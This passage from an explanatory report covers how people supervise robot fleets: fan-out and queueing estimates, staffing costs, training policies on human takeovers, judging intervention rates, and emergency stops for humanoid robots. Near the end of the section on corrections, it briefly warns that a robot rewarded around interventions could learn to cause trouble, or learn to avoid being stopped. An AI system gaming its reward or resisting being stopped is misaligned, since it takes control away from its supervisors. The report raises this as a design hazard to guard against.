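FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. The fan-out, or number of robots one person can supervise, is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6. While the supervisor attends to one robot, the other five work alone, and the first won't need help again until the others have each had a turn. If the supervisor also needs a minute to catch up on each robot's situation, interaction time rises to 3 minutes and the fan-out falls to 10 ÷ 3 + 1 ≈ 4.3, or four robots in practice.

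Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, count only the robots that are making progress. Some robots keep working while they get attention, as a car keeps moving while its driver steers, but others stop, as a factory robot does while someone sets it up. If each of the six search robots stands still during its 2 minutes of attention, one person can still serve all six, but only five are working at any moment.

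Neglect time also depends on the supervisor. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it by putting simulated robots in random places and timing how long each ran before stopping. The results were too high, because users redirected robots before they reached a dead end and gave short, easy goals to robots they did not trust with longer ones. The novices in the tunnel experiment, who stepped in early, would have had a lower fan-out than the experts with the same robot.

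A longer neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person can neglect a slower robot for longer because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot also gets less done. A robot can work for hours on one very detailed instruction, but giving that instruction may take so long that its supervisor can handle fewer robots than before.

### Why the real number is lower

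Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, although the formula treats it as fixed. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, regaining awareness of its situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. Giving the command is usually a minor part. Choosing a robot and regaining awareness take little time with one robot but more with each robot added, so adding a seventh also increases the time the operator needs for each of the other six.

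The formula also assumes that each robot needs help just as the supervisor becomes free. Real robots get into trouble at irregular times and have to queue. The table is based on a standard queueing model for machines that share one repairer, with the same averages of 10 and 2 minutes but with both times varying at random.

| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before help starts | Robots working alone at any moment |
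|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 1.3 min | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 2.8 min | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 5.2 min | 4.6 |
| 12 | almost 100% | 12.1 min | 5.0 |

A supervisor of six robots is idle almost a fifth of the time, yet a robot in trouble waits nearly 3 minutes on average for 2 minutes of help. Doubling the team to twelve keeps only one more robot working at any given time and makes the average wait more than four times as long.

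The average wait also doesn't show which waits cause serious damage. Suppose robot A stops at a closed door just as robot B starts to slip on loose rubble. B will roll over in five minutes. For each robot, the supervisor needs one minute to understand the situation and two to fix it. A supervisor who helps A first will need six minutes to finish with both, and B will already have rolled over.

| Order | A recovers after | B recovers after | Result |
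|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 3 min | 6 min, too late | B rolls over |
| B first | 6 min | 3 min | Both recover |

If B were not about to fall, helping A first would lose the same amount of time as helping B first, so a supervisor who looked only at idle robots would have no reason to choose B. A supervisor who starts with A can still save B by switching within two minutes, but may then need another minute to remember what was wrong with A. A household service could face the same choice between a robot that has dropped a towel and one that has left a pan on a lit stove.

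### Limits measured in experiments

*How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviews 35 non-military studies in which one person controlled up to 20 robots. The studies mostly used search-and-rescue tasks, and few tested for the point at which an extra robot stops helping. *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision* (Wong and Seet, 2017) reviews experiments on how the supervisor's workload grows. The table combines results from both reviews with results from two simulated urban searches, reported in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008) and its follow-up, *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots* (Wang, Lewis and colleagues, 2009).

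| Experiment | Task | Robots per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouvain and Wolf, 2002 | Inspecting areas on a map | 2, 4 or 8 | Workload rose significantly at 8 |
| Crandall and Cummings, 2007 | Search and rescue | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Performance levelled off at about 6 |
| *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, 2008 | Simulated urban search | 4, 8 or 12 | Performance rose from 4 to 8, then fell |
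| Adams, 2009 | Moving materials | 1, 2 or 4 | Workload was significantly higher with 4 |
| Wang, Lewis and colleagues, 2009 | Simulated urban search | 4, 8 or 12 | Fan-out of about 9 |

The often-cited limit of four to eight robots does not seem to have been measured. It most closely resembles the 2008 result, in which performance improved between four and eight robots. The researchers chose to test teams of four, eight and twelve, so the result shows that eight robots were better than four or twelve. The paper describes its findings as consistent with a limit of 8 to 12 robots under direct human control. The fan-out of nine is an estimate, since nobody in the 2009 experiment controlled nine robots.

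The queueing table does not predict the fall in performance at twelve robots, because in the table an extra robot never reduces the number at work. A likely reason for the difference is that the model keeps interaction time at 2 minutes, while a real supervisor with twelve robots takes longer to choose between them and regain awareness of what each is doing. Workload in the 2008 experiment rose with every increase in team size.

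These limits apply to people who direct robots individually. In *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control*, for example, participants who set waypoints for twelve robots were at or over their limits. One person can supervise many more robots if the robots are more capable and can keep working while they wait for that person's attention. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009), each participant used 200 simulated searchers to look for five missing people in a wilderness. The searchers reported objects, and the participant decided which ones belonged to a missing person.

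In one experiment with 12 people, doubling the number of irrelevant objects from 200 to 400 made objects wait about four times as long for a decision under mixed initiative. But this did not significantly affect how soon participants found the missing people, because the searchers kept covering ground in the meantime. A robot wedged under a beam cannot do that, so this result is weak evidence about stuck robots.

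*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) covers the largest field test, a series of exercises at US Army urban training sites that were part of a DARPA programme on swarms of drones and ground vehicles. The commander chose a "play" for a group of vehicles to carry out and made small adjustments, rather than driving individual vehicles, as Julie Adams explained in Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm 100 robots study finds*. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time, but the missions still went ahead, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

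The "single human" in such an exercise also has colleagues. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five roles on one team in the same programme: commander, swarm operator, health engineer, field operations officer and field support. The commander planned the mission and did not command the swarm directly. One person can therefore choose tasks for a hundred robots while several others keep them running.

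Recent robot arms need so little help on some tasks that the formula gives very high numbers of robots per operator. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured one robot on four tasks. On the easiest, it worked for 2,472 seconds and needed 21 seconds of intervention. The paper estimates that ten such robots would take up 8.5% of one operator's time on that task and 30.8% on the most demanding one. By the same calculation, a fully occupied operator could serve about 118 robots on the easiest task or 32 on the most demanding. The paper did not test any team of robots, and it warns that these averages do not bound the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times.

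### Ranking robots for attention

If several robots need help at once, software can decide which one gets it first. An influential early method was Fleet-DAgger, which Ryan Hoque, Ken Goldberg and colleagues published in 2022 for fleets with more robots than supervisors. It repeatedly scores every robot and assigns the available people to those with the highest priority. Robots that have failed and need a reset come first. Robots whose policy is uncertain come second, and the software detects this uncertainty by comparing the actions that several versions of the policy would choose. Robots at high risk come third, meaning those that a trained model estimates have a poor chance of completing the task.

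Fleet-DAgger assumes that a person can switch instantly from one robot to another. In the example with the door and the rubble, robot A has already stopped, while B is still moving and only at risk, so a ranking that puts failures first would send the supervisor to A. With instant switching, A would recover after two minutes and B after four, a minute before it would have rolled over. But if the supervisor needs a minute to understand each situation, B would roll over before the supervisor could finish helping it.

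A ranking for real supervisors would need to include the time left before damage occurs and the time lost in switching between robots. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski describe a 2014 model by Leonard Breslow and colleagues that accounts for the time left, because several robots are likely to need attention at once. Since switching takes time, it can also be better to finish with a low-ranked robot than to leave it halfway through, as long as nothing urgent is waiting.

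### Two people and twelve robots

Another way to reduce the time and attention lost in switching between robots is to divide the supervisor's job. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator walks among the robots, watches them work and tidies the scene between attempts. A teleoperator stays in one place with a virtual-reality headset and takes over when a robot needs help.

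A takeover works as follows:

1. The floor operator sees that a robot is about to fail and presses a key on a portable keyboard. A trained model that predicts failures can also trigger the takeover.
2. The robot discards the movements it had planned and waits.
3. The teleoperator receives a notification, and the system sends that robot's camera images to the headset.
4. The teleoperator guides the robot out of trouble.
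5. When the attempt ends, the robot locks itself in place so that the floor operator can safely reset the scene.

The floor operator makes the choice, so the teleoperator does not have to monitor twelve video feeds, and neither has to alternate between watching, steering and resetting. Dividing the work this way also reduces training. A good teleoperator may need weeks or months to learn consistent movements, such as slowing down to insert a test tube, but the floor operator does not need this skill.

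The robots did four laboratory tasks, including putting a beaker in a refrigerator and moving test tubes between racks. After one or two rounds of training on the collected data, their success rates rose from 20–55% to 80–95%. Every comparison in the paper used the same two people and twelve robots, so the experiments measured the effect of a new way of selecting training data. They did not test whether two specialists do better than two people who each look after six robots, or whether twelve is the right number of robots.

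Two people supervise twelve robots, an average of six each, but both have to serve all twelve. If three robots need a takeover at the same moment, two must wait for the one teleoperator, even if the floor operator is free. In the laboratory, waiting only delays the work a little. The robots are stationary and repeat short tasks with time limits of 60 to 200 seconds, and the worst likely outcome is a spilled beaker. Both operators know the tasks well, so they can quickly understand what has gone wrong.

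A robot in service could be easier to supervise in one respect, because it would probably need fewer takeovers. During training data collection, the floor operator deliberately sets up scenes in which the policy often fails, because these produce the most useful data.

Homes have no floor operator to help a robot in trouble. An owner could press a button and pick up what the robot has dropped, but only when at home and willing to help, which defeats much of the purpose of buying one. A remote operator switching between homes would also need longer to understand each kitchen, because their layouts differ. In a collapsed building, nobody can walk up to a robot to reset it, and a robot waiting for help may lose its radio link or block a passage.

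### What different staffing ratios cost

The number of home robots each operator supervises largely determines whether remote help is affordable. NEO costs $499 a month to rent. Suppose a robot works two hours a day, or 60 hours a month, and an operator costs $25 an hour.

| Robots per operator | Operator cost per robot per month |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 |
| 4 | $375 |
| 6 | $250 |
| 12 | $125 |

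With one operator per robot, wages alone would be about three times the rental fee. A company might accept this for a while because the operators' work also produces training data. Each operator would have to serve more than three robots for the fees to cover the wages, and the fees must also pay for the robots.

One person can already supervise four robots in a laboratory. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two people spent 64 person-hours producing 600 demonstrations by hand. Four robots under one supervisor later recorded another 600 attempts in 6 to 8.5 person-hours, including the time the supervisor spent only watching. Each attempt therefore took much less human time than a demonstration, but not all the attempts were equivalent to human demonstrations, so these figures don't directly compare the labour needed for the same job.

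A home service would also have to staff for its busiest hours. Many households want the kitchen cleaned after dinner, so robots in the same time zone would tend to need help at the same time. A company that hired enough operators for average demand would have long queues in the evening and idle operators in the morning. It could spread demand by scheduling chores that can wait, such as folding laundry, for quieter hours.

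It could also let any free operator take the next robot, which *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* calls a call centre, instead of giving each operator a fixed group. With the earlier figures of 10 and 2 minutes, a robot would wait 2.8 minutes on average if two operators had six robots each, and 2.0 minutes if they shared all twelve, because one could help while the other was busy. But if sharing meant that operators knew the homes less well and needed an extra minute each time, the wait would rise to 5.5 minutes. Sharing therefore suits simple, similar problems better than ones that depend on knowing the home.

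Rescue teams usually have several people for each robot. *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Hooey, Kaber and colleagues, 2017) notes that a common aim is for one person to control several unmanned vehicles, but that a single vehicle typically requires several operators. The crew in the 2011 tunnel trial, for example, had three people for two robots.

Even when one person directs a team of robots, other people have to handle them. For the missions in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022), at least two people had to lift each robot into position. Software helped a single supervisor schedule tasks, but its first version did not work well with several real robots, partly because of problems such as loose cables and sensors that failed to start. In the Brisbane missions, Robinson and colleagues assigned a safety observer to each robot, so counting the operator,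 there were more people than robots.

The extra people are easier to justify in a rescue than in a home, because missing a survivor is far worse than using an extra hour of an operator's time. Wong and Seet cite a finding by Burke and Murphy that operators with good situation awareness were nine times more likely to spot victims in a search task. A second person who watches the images while the first drives may therefore be more useful than a second robot. But fire chiefs at the World Trade Center wanted as few people as possible in the danger area, so a team that needs several people per robot does best to keep most of them outside it.

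## How robots learn from human interventions

Training robots on their supervisors' interventions can reduce the supervisors' workload, because the robots need fewer interventions over time. A takeover shows what a person did in a situation the robot was handling badly, and ordinary demonstrations contain few such situations.

### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

The simplest way to train a policy is behavioural cloning. People do a task many times by teleoperation, and software adjusts the policy until its actions match theirs. A policy trained this way recovers poorly from small errors. Suppose a robot is hanging a mug on a holder and its gripper drifts a centimetre to the left. The demonstrators never drifted, so the recordings contain no example of moving back. If the robot's next action is wrong, it moves even further from anything in the recordings.

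Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how fast such errors can grow. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrations cover, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps. In a task of 100 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, a robot would average 0.1 mistakes per run if each mistake affected only one step. But if a mistake puts it off course for the rest of the run, an error at the first step spoils 100 steps, an error at the second spoils 99, and so on. The average is then about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or 5 mistakes, and the formula's upper limit is 10. Doubling the task's length doubles the figure for isolated mistakes but roughly quadruples the other two.

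More demonstrations do not necessarily solve this, because nearly all of them show everything going well. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 3.68% of the recordings in DROID, a large robot dataset, contained any recovery from a mistake. It also notes that even with more than 5,000 demonstrations, the best specialised policies put a T-shirt on a hanger only about 75% of the time.

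### From DAgger to human takeovers

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot acts, an expert gives the correct action for every situation it reaches, and software retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. Behavioural cloning and DAgger both minimise a loss, ℓ(s, π), which measures how much the policy π differs from the expert in situation s. They average it over different situations:

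- behavioural cloning minimises E[ℓ(s, π)] for s drawn from the situations the expert reaches;
- DAgger minimises E[ℓ(s, π)] for s drawn from the situations the policy itself reaches.

With DAgger, the policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε plus a constant. Here T is the number of steps in a run, ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert does everything afterwards. If an expert can always recover from a mistake within three steps, u is 3 and the first term is 3 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.3. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u is 100 and the term is 10 again. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for a robot that can smash a glass or fall down a shaft.

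DAgger is also awkward for human experts. A person asked to steer a car that ignores the steering wheel gets no feedback and steers badly. In some versions, control switches at random between the person and the robot, which feels like a delay in the controls. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the person decide when to take over and keep full control until the danger has passed. Only the person's actions during these takeovers go into the new training data. In a simulated driving task, policies trained this way improved faster and more steadily than with DAgger or behavioural cloning. Kelly and colleagues warn that their method does not suit work in which people cannot quickly recognise danger and react.

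Most later systems use some version of this cycle:

1. Developers train a first policy on demonstrations.
2. The robot runs the policy on the real task while a person or a program monitors it.
3. When failure seems near, a person takes over, and the system records what the robot sensed and what the person did.
4. Software gives each part of the recording a weight, so that useful parts count for more.
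5. Developers retrain the policy on the old and new data together.
6. The robot goes back to work with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

Who or what should start a takeover is still an open question. One answer is Fleet-DAgger's ranking of robots. In *Reward-DAgger* (2026), a program that estimates the robot's progress triggers the takeover. *BlenDAgger* (2026) blends the person's commands with the policy's instead of using full takeovers.

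### How Sirius weights the data

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system tested on assembly and packing tasks. Sirius sorts its data into four types and gives human interventions half of the total weight in training. It gives no weight to the 15 steps before each takeover, because the robot was probably already making a mistake. Those steps last about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time.

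The table applies these rules to an invented dataset. The weight is the share in training divided by the share in the recordings.

| Type of data | Share of recordings | Share in training | Weight of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot working normally | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Last 15 steps before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Human interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |

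Training then maximises the average of w × log π(a|s), where w is the weight and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in situation s. In this example, matching one step of an intervention counts as much as matching about eleven steps of the robot's normal work. In simulation, Liu and colleagues varied the share for interventions and found that the policy did best at one half. They suggest that a smaller share makes too little use of the corrections, while a larger one leaves too little variety in the data.

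### ARMADA: detecting failure, rewinding and handing over

Sirius needs one person to watch each robot all the time. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, describe a system in which a program watches several robots and calls a person only when one seems to be failing. It works as follows:

1. The policy converts each set of camera images into a list of numbers that summarises what the robot sees. A program called FLOAT compares the sequence of summaries so far with every demonstration. It pairs up moments so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and the mismatch with the closest demonstration is the FLOAT index.
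2. FLOAT raises an alarm if the index passes a threshold, which the researchers set using the indices of successful runs.
3. If necessary, the robot rewinds to the latest moment when the index was at most a fifth of its current value. An alarm at 0.50, for example, would send it back to the last moment with an index of 0.10 or less. Meanwhile, a person restores the scene, perhaps by standing a fallen mug upright.
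4. The robot's request joins a queue. The oldest request goes to an operator who is free, and that person takes over and completes the difficult part.

Yu and colleagues tested this on four tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They report an average accuracy of nearly 95% for FLOAT, giving equal weight to catching failures and to leaving successful runs alone. In a comparison with two other detectors, FLOAT caught 98% of failures with the marbles but only 78% with the mug, and it raised false alarms in about 18% of the successful mug runs. One false alarm came when the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug that it eventually hung correctly.

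The researchers trained the first policy for each task on 50 demonstrations, then retrained it twice on data from its own runs. The average success rate rose by 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the improvement with Sirius. The intervention rate fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius.

ARMADA's intervention rate also started higher, because rewinding creates extra work for people. Its larger fall of 23.3 points does not by itself show that its operators ended up with less to do than Sirius's. For example, if ARMADA's rate fell from 60% to 36.7% and Sirius's fell from 30% to 21.2%, ARMADA would still need more help at the end.

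Rewinding made the corrections more useful, and the policies improved noticeably less without it. A mug lying on its side may be difficult even for a human operator to hang, so taking over then teaches the robot little. If someone restores the scene first, a mistake that would have ruined the run only sets the robot back a few steps. DAgger's guarantee is useful when mistakes can be recovered from this quickly. As with other resets, someone must be beside the robot, unless a remote operator can restore the scene using the robot's own hands.

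Some failures remained after retraining because the robot misjudged how a mug was turned or how deep it sat in the gripper. A correction shows the right movement, but a policy that cannot distinguish two positions of the mug cannot learn which movement each one needs. Better cameras or image processing may help more than further human takeovers.

### Corrections in household tasks

In a method developed by Hu and colleagues, an operator who takes over first moves the robot back to a familiar position, then shows it how to complete that part of the task. The recording ends when that part is done. The robot learns both movements, so it can later back out of a mistake and try again without help.

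Retrying can make a robot much more reliable. If each attempt to get a shirt onto a hanger succeeds 60% of the time, and the robot always recovers from a failure, it succeeds within three attempts 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% of the time. If it recovers from only 90% of its failures, it still succeeds about 89% of the time. Moving back to retry is often easier to learn than the task itself, because the robot can start again from many positions, while a shirt fits on a hanger in only a few. On hanging shirts, sealing containers and packing takeaway boxes, the method did better than earlier ones with about a tenth of the data. It suits tasks in which a failed attempt does no damage.

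The American company Physical Intelligence combined human corrections with the robot's own practice. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of robot arms to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. One network, the policy, controls the arms, and a second estimates how much time remains until the task is complete. The software uses these estimates to label each of the robot's actions as good or bad, but it labels every human correction as good. The policy learns from all the data and is instructed to act in the "good" way when the robot is at work.

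Adding data from the robots' own runs roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled the number of successes per hour for making espresso and folding a varied load of laundry. The final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, for which the researchers measured success on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robots also folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

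The corrections explain only part of this improvement. When the robots folded T-shirts and shorts, the researchers retrained them only on unassisted runs, and successes per hour still rose by 50%. In another test without corrections, a policy that had often folded a shirt with its collar the wrong way learned to fold it correctly 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, while practice improves details such as speed.

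Zhai and colleagues supervised twelve laboratory robots, and their results allow a clearer comparison of success rates before and after training, but the robots worked at fixed stations. To get equally good data on household chores, a company would need many recordings from real kitchens, which would require its customers' permission.

### What a falling intervention rate proves

Developers often present a falling intervention rate as evidence that a robot is improving. The rate also depends on which chores the robot does and who supervises it, as an invented example illustrates.

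In March, a home robot does 200 chores and makes an error in 80 of them. Thirty of these errors would ruin the chore without help, and the robot would recover from the other 50 by itself. The supervisor steps in for all 30 serious errors and for 30 of the minor ones, so the intervention rate is 30%. In June, the robot does another 200 chores and the supervisor steps in 30 times, which halves the rate to 15%. The table gives four possible explanations for the drop.

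| | Chores with errors | Interventions (serious + minor errors) | Ruined chores | Failures if the robot repeats the March chores without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80 | 30 + 30 | 0 | 30 |
| June: better robot | 40 | 15 + 15 | 0 | 15 |
| June: easier chores | 40 | 15 + 15 | 0 | 30 |
| June: less attentive supervisor | 80 | 15 + 15 | 15 | 30 |
| June: higher threshold for stepping in | 80 | 30 + 0 | 0 | 30 |

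The intervention rate in June is the same in every case, but the robot has improved in only one of them. The most informative test is to repeat a fixed set of chores without help, since only a better robot would fail less often. Liu and colleagues tested each Sirius policy this way, but ran it only 32 times on each real-world task. With that few runs, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from 66% to 94%.

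Other measurements can help distinguish between the remaining explanations. Recording the type and difficulty of each chore would show whether the work had become easier. A second person could check the supervisor's attention by reviewing the chores in which nobody stepped in and counting the errors and ruined results. For each takeover, the reviewer could also note how serious the error was at that point and how long it had lasted. If the supervisor had raised the threshold for taking over, takeovers for minor errors would become rare, while those for serious errors would continue.

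A higher threshold can be an improvement, as it was for the experienced supervisors in the simulated tunnels, who gave the robot more time to recover. It can also result from trusting the robot too much. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) expected supervisors to become more tolerant and less attentive as a robot improved, so they raised the target threshold during their experiments. Several explanations may apply at once. A robot could also improve while its intervention rate stayed the same, if its owner gave it harder chores as it got better.

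In ARMADA, a program raised the alarm, so the fall in interventions is unlikely to be due to a distracted supervisor. But the researchers recalibrated the program's threshold in each round, which may have changed the number of alarms. The rise in success rates is better evidence that the robots improved.

Liu and colleagues measured workload as the share of steps in which the operator was in control, which they acknowledge is simplistic. Even a real fall in this share may not save much labour, because the operator also had to watch the robot during all the other steps. If the share falls from 30% to 15% but the operator still cannot look away, that person can still supervise only one robot.

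### Corrections that teach the wrong lesson

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that adding corrections to the data helps only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter. A late takeover can fail to meet both conditions. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that drifts off its path until a person takes control just before it would hit a tree. The recording shows how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the path.

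In one test, a simulated humanoid learned from equal amounts of data with short, medium and long delays. Its runs ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones. The supervisor was a program, because the humanoid was too difficult for people to control.

Delay also makes it harder to decide which of the robot's actions were bad. Sirius discards the last two seconds before a takeover. If a distracted operator took five seconds to react, about three seconds of the mistake, or 22 steps, would stay in the data as normal behavior. A method that treats a lack of intervention as approval can do even worse. In a highway simulation with human supervisors, a policy trained by one such method crashed or left the road in every run.

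Zhu and colleagues account for late takeovers by asking supervisors afterwards how late they were, on a scale from 1 (a minor slip) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). Software then estimates which earlier actions led to the takeover. On the highway, 34% of runs ended in a crash or off the road with this method, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The advantage was much smaller at a simulated junction. The method depends on honest answers, and a supervisor whose employer tracks reaction times may hesitate to choose 4.

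Even a timely correction can be poor. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm. They tended to step in when progress stalled, and their corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations. Some corrections followed a different strategy from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Either side can work, but a robot that mixes the two may reach for the middle or switch sides halfway.

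One person's habits are hard to detect when that person supplies all the corrections. Liu and colleagues used a single operator for each task and warn that the operator's skill and tolerance of risk may have affected their results. Several operators would reveal such habits but also add more strategies to the data.

The robot may also misinterpret a good correction. If someone moves its arm while it is closing a lid, the recording does not show whether the angle, the force or the position was wrong. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), the person also describes the intended behaviour in words, and a vision-language model proposes explanations for the software to test. *BEE* (2026) infers what matters from the corrections themselves. If people's corrections are consistent in one direction of movement but vary in another, the policy follows them closely only in the first. This policy succeeded in 91.2%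 of attempts on average, compared with 57.5% for the better of two alternatives.

Neither approach helps if the person intervened because of something the robot cannot sense. An owner who knows a pan is hot may pull the robot's hand away from it. Without a heat sensor, the robot may learn to avoid all pans, or learn nothing useful.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints about what to try. Their robot earns a bonus for the actions that a person takes during an intervention, and the bonuses become rarer as interventions do. Reinforcement learning normally passes part of a reward back to the actions that led to it, so the robot could learn to get into trouble because help follows. With a bonus of 10 and a typical discount of 10% per step, the mistake just before the takeover would earn 9, and the one before that 8.1. To prevent this, the method estimates future rewards with a separate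 network trained without the bonus. Penalizing each intervention instead could teach the robot to avoid being stopped.

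## Stopping the robot, and what it does when contact is lost

A robot that had learned to avoid being stopped would be dangerous, but a robot can also do harm by stopping in the wrong way. Cutting the power leaves a tracked machine in place on a level floor, but it would make a humanoid on a staircase fall on anyone below. The supervisor may also be too far away to act in time, or have no connection to the robot, and then the robot can only follow rules that someone gave it earlier.

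### Three ways to stop

Engineers divide stops into three basic categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. In a category 1 stop, the robot brakes under control and then loses power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on. Reaching a safe state, in which the robot can remain without endangering anyone, may take several more steps, such as putting down a load and kneeling. The sensors, motors and software must all keep working until the last step.

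Cutting the power is a suitable way to stop a robot that stays upright without it. A two-legged robot needs its motors to balance, so it falls when the power is cut. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that this could be more dangerous than the original hazard. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) puts the average humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and warns that one that collapses could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. NEO, which has a soft covering, is about as tall but weighs 30 kilograms, so it would hit the floor or a person with less than half the energy.

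According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, the emergency button on one four-legged robot cuts power to all the motors but does not lock the legs, so the robot can still slide or roll on stairs and slopes.

| Robot | If the power is cut | Usually better |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked robot on level ground | It halts and stays upright | Cutting the power is enough |
| Four-legged robot on stairs | Its legs give way and it may slide or roll | Lower the body, then cut the power |
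| Drone in the air | It drops | Land first |
| Two-legged robot with empty hands | It falls | Stop walking, kneel or sit, then cut the power |
| Two-legged robot holding a hot pan | It falls and spills the contents | Put the pan down, then kneel and cut the power |

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot. Its safety controller was outside the robot, so a communication problem could make the robot fall. The company later put a separate safety computer inside Digit and added a category 1 stop, which also takes effect if the robot loses its connection. In the field, Digit has still worked behind barriers that keep people away.

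Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told MIT Technology Review that the robot gets a fixed time to reach a safe state before it switches off. It might let go of whatever it is carrying and get down on all fours. Letting go is reasonable with a plastic container in a warehouse, but not with a pan of hot oil. If the nearest heatproof surface is two metres away and the robot walks at half a metre per second, it needs four seconds to get there and perhaps three more to put the pan down. With a five-second limit, the robot would still be holding the pan when it lost power. A longer limit would give a malfunctioning robot more time to do damage.

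The right stop also depends on the reason for it. If a child has run in front of the robot, it should stand still and hold the pan level. If its wrist is overheating, it should put the pan down at the nearest safe place. If its arm is swinging out of control, cutting the power may be best even though the oil will spill. A single red button doesn't distinguish between these cases. Some machines do separate emergencies from ordinary pauses. SoftBank Robotics' *How do I stop the Machine in an emergency?* tells users of one of the company's cleaning robots to pause it with the normal start/stop button and to keep the emergency button, which also sends an alert, for real emergencies.

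Wheeled warehouse robots often stop automatically when a person comes too close. Melonee Wise of Agility Robotics argues in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that this does not work well for humanoids, because they are meant to touch things. A home robot that stopped whenever someone came near could not hand that person a glass of water.

### Who can stop the robot, and how far it travels first

In a home, the owner is often the person closest to the robot. NEO accepts spoken commands and has a phone app, according to 1X's *NEO*. But a guest may not have the app, and the robot may not recognise a command shouted over a running tap. Anyone can press a button on the robot's body, but they have to come within reach of its arms and close enough for it to fall on them. A remote operator can stop the robot from a safe distance but reacts to delayed video.

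A rescue supervisor outside the rubble has no safety observers beside the robot, as the Brisbane missions did, and depends on the radio link.

Suppose a remote operator is guiding a home robot at 1.4 metres per second, the walking speed 1X lists for NEO, when a child steps into its path. The picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes 0.6 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot. In that one second, the robot travels 1.4 metres before it begins to brake.

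The full stopping distance is vt + v²/(2a), where v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate. The table uses an assumed braking rate of 2 metres per second every second.

| Who or what reacts | Delay | Stopping distance at 1.4 m/s | Stopping distance at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own sensors | 0.1 s | 0.6 m | 0.1 m |
| Attentive remote operator | 1 s | 1.9 m | 0.6 m |
| Slower remote operator | 2 s | 3.3 m | 1.1 m |

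Two seconds is a realistic reaction time, since it was the average for the operator who supervised Sirius. Making the robot walk more slowly can shorten its stopping distance more than improving the connection. With a delay of one second, slowing to 0.5 metres per second shortens the distance by 1.3 metres, while halving the delay shortens it by only 0.7 metres.

An operator has even less time to stop a moving arm. 1X lists a hand speed of 8 metres per second, so a hand could move 80 centimetres in a tenth of a second. No remote operator could react that quickly, so the robot itself has to limit its speed and force.

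A humanoid robot cannot depend on a remote connection for balance. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid control system that chooses movements 200 times a second and adjusts the joints about a thousand times a second. If that system ran remotely, an interruption of a tenth of a second would make the robot miss 20 movement choices and about 100 joint adjustments. Planning is much slower and can tolerate some delay, so a distant computer or person can tell the robot where to go.

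Search robots generally move more slowly. The distances covered in the Brisbane missions work out to an average of about a quarter of a metre per second for each robot, including the time it stood still. At that speed, a delay of a second or two matters little, but a robot out of contact for ten minutes could travel 150 metres before anyone could stop it.

### Searching without contact

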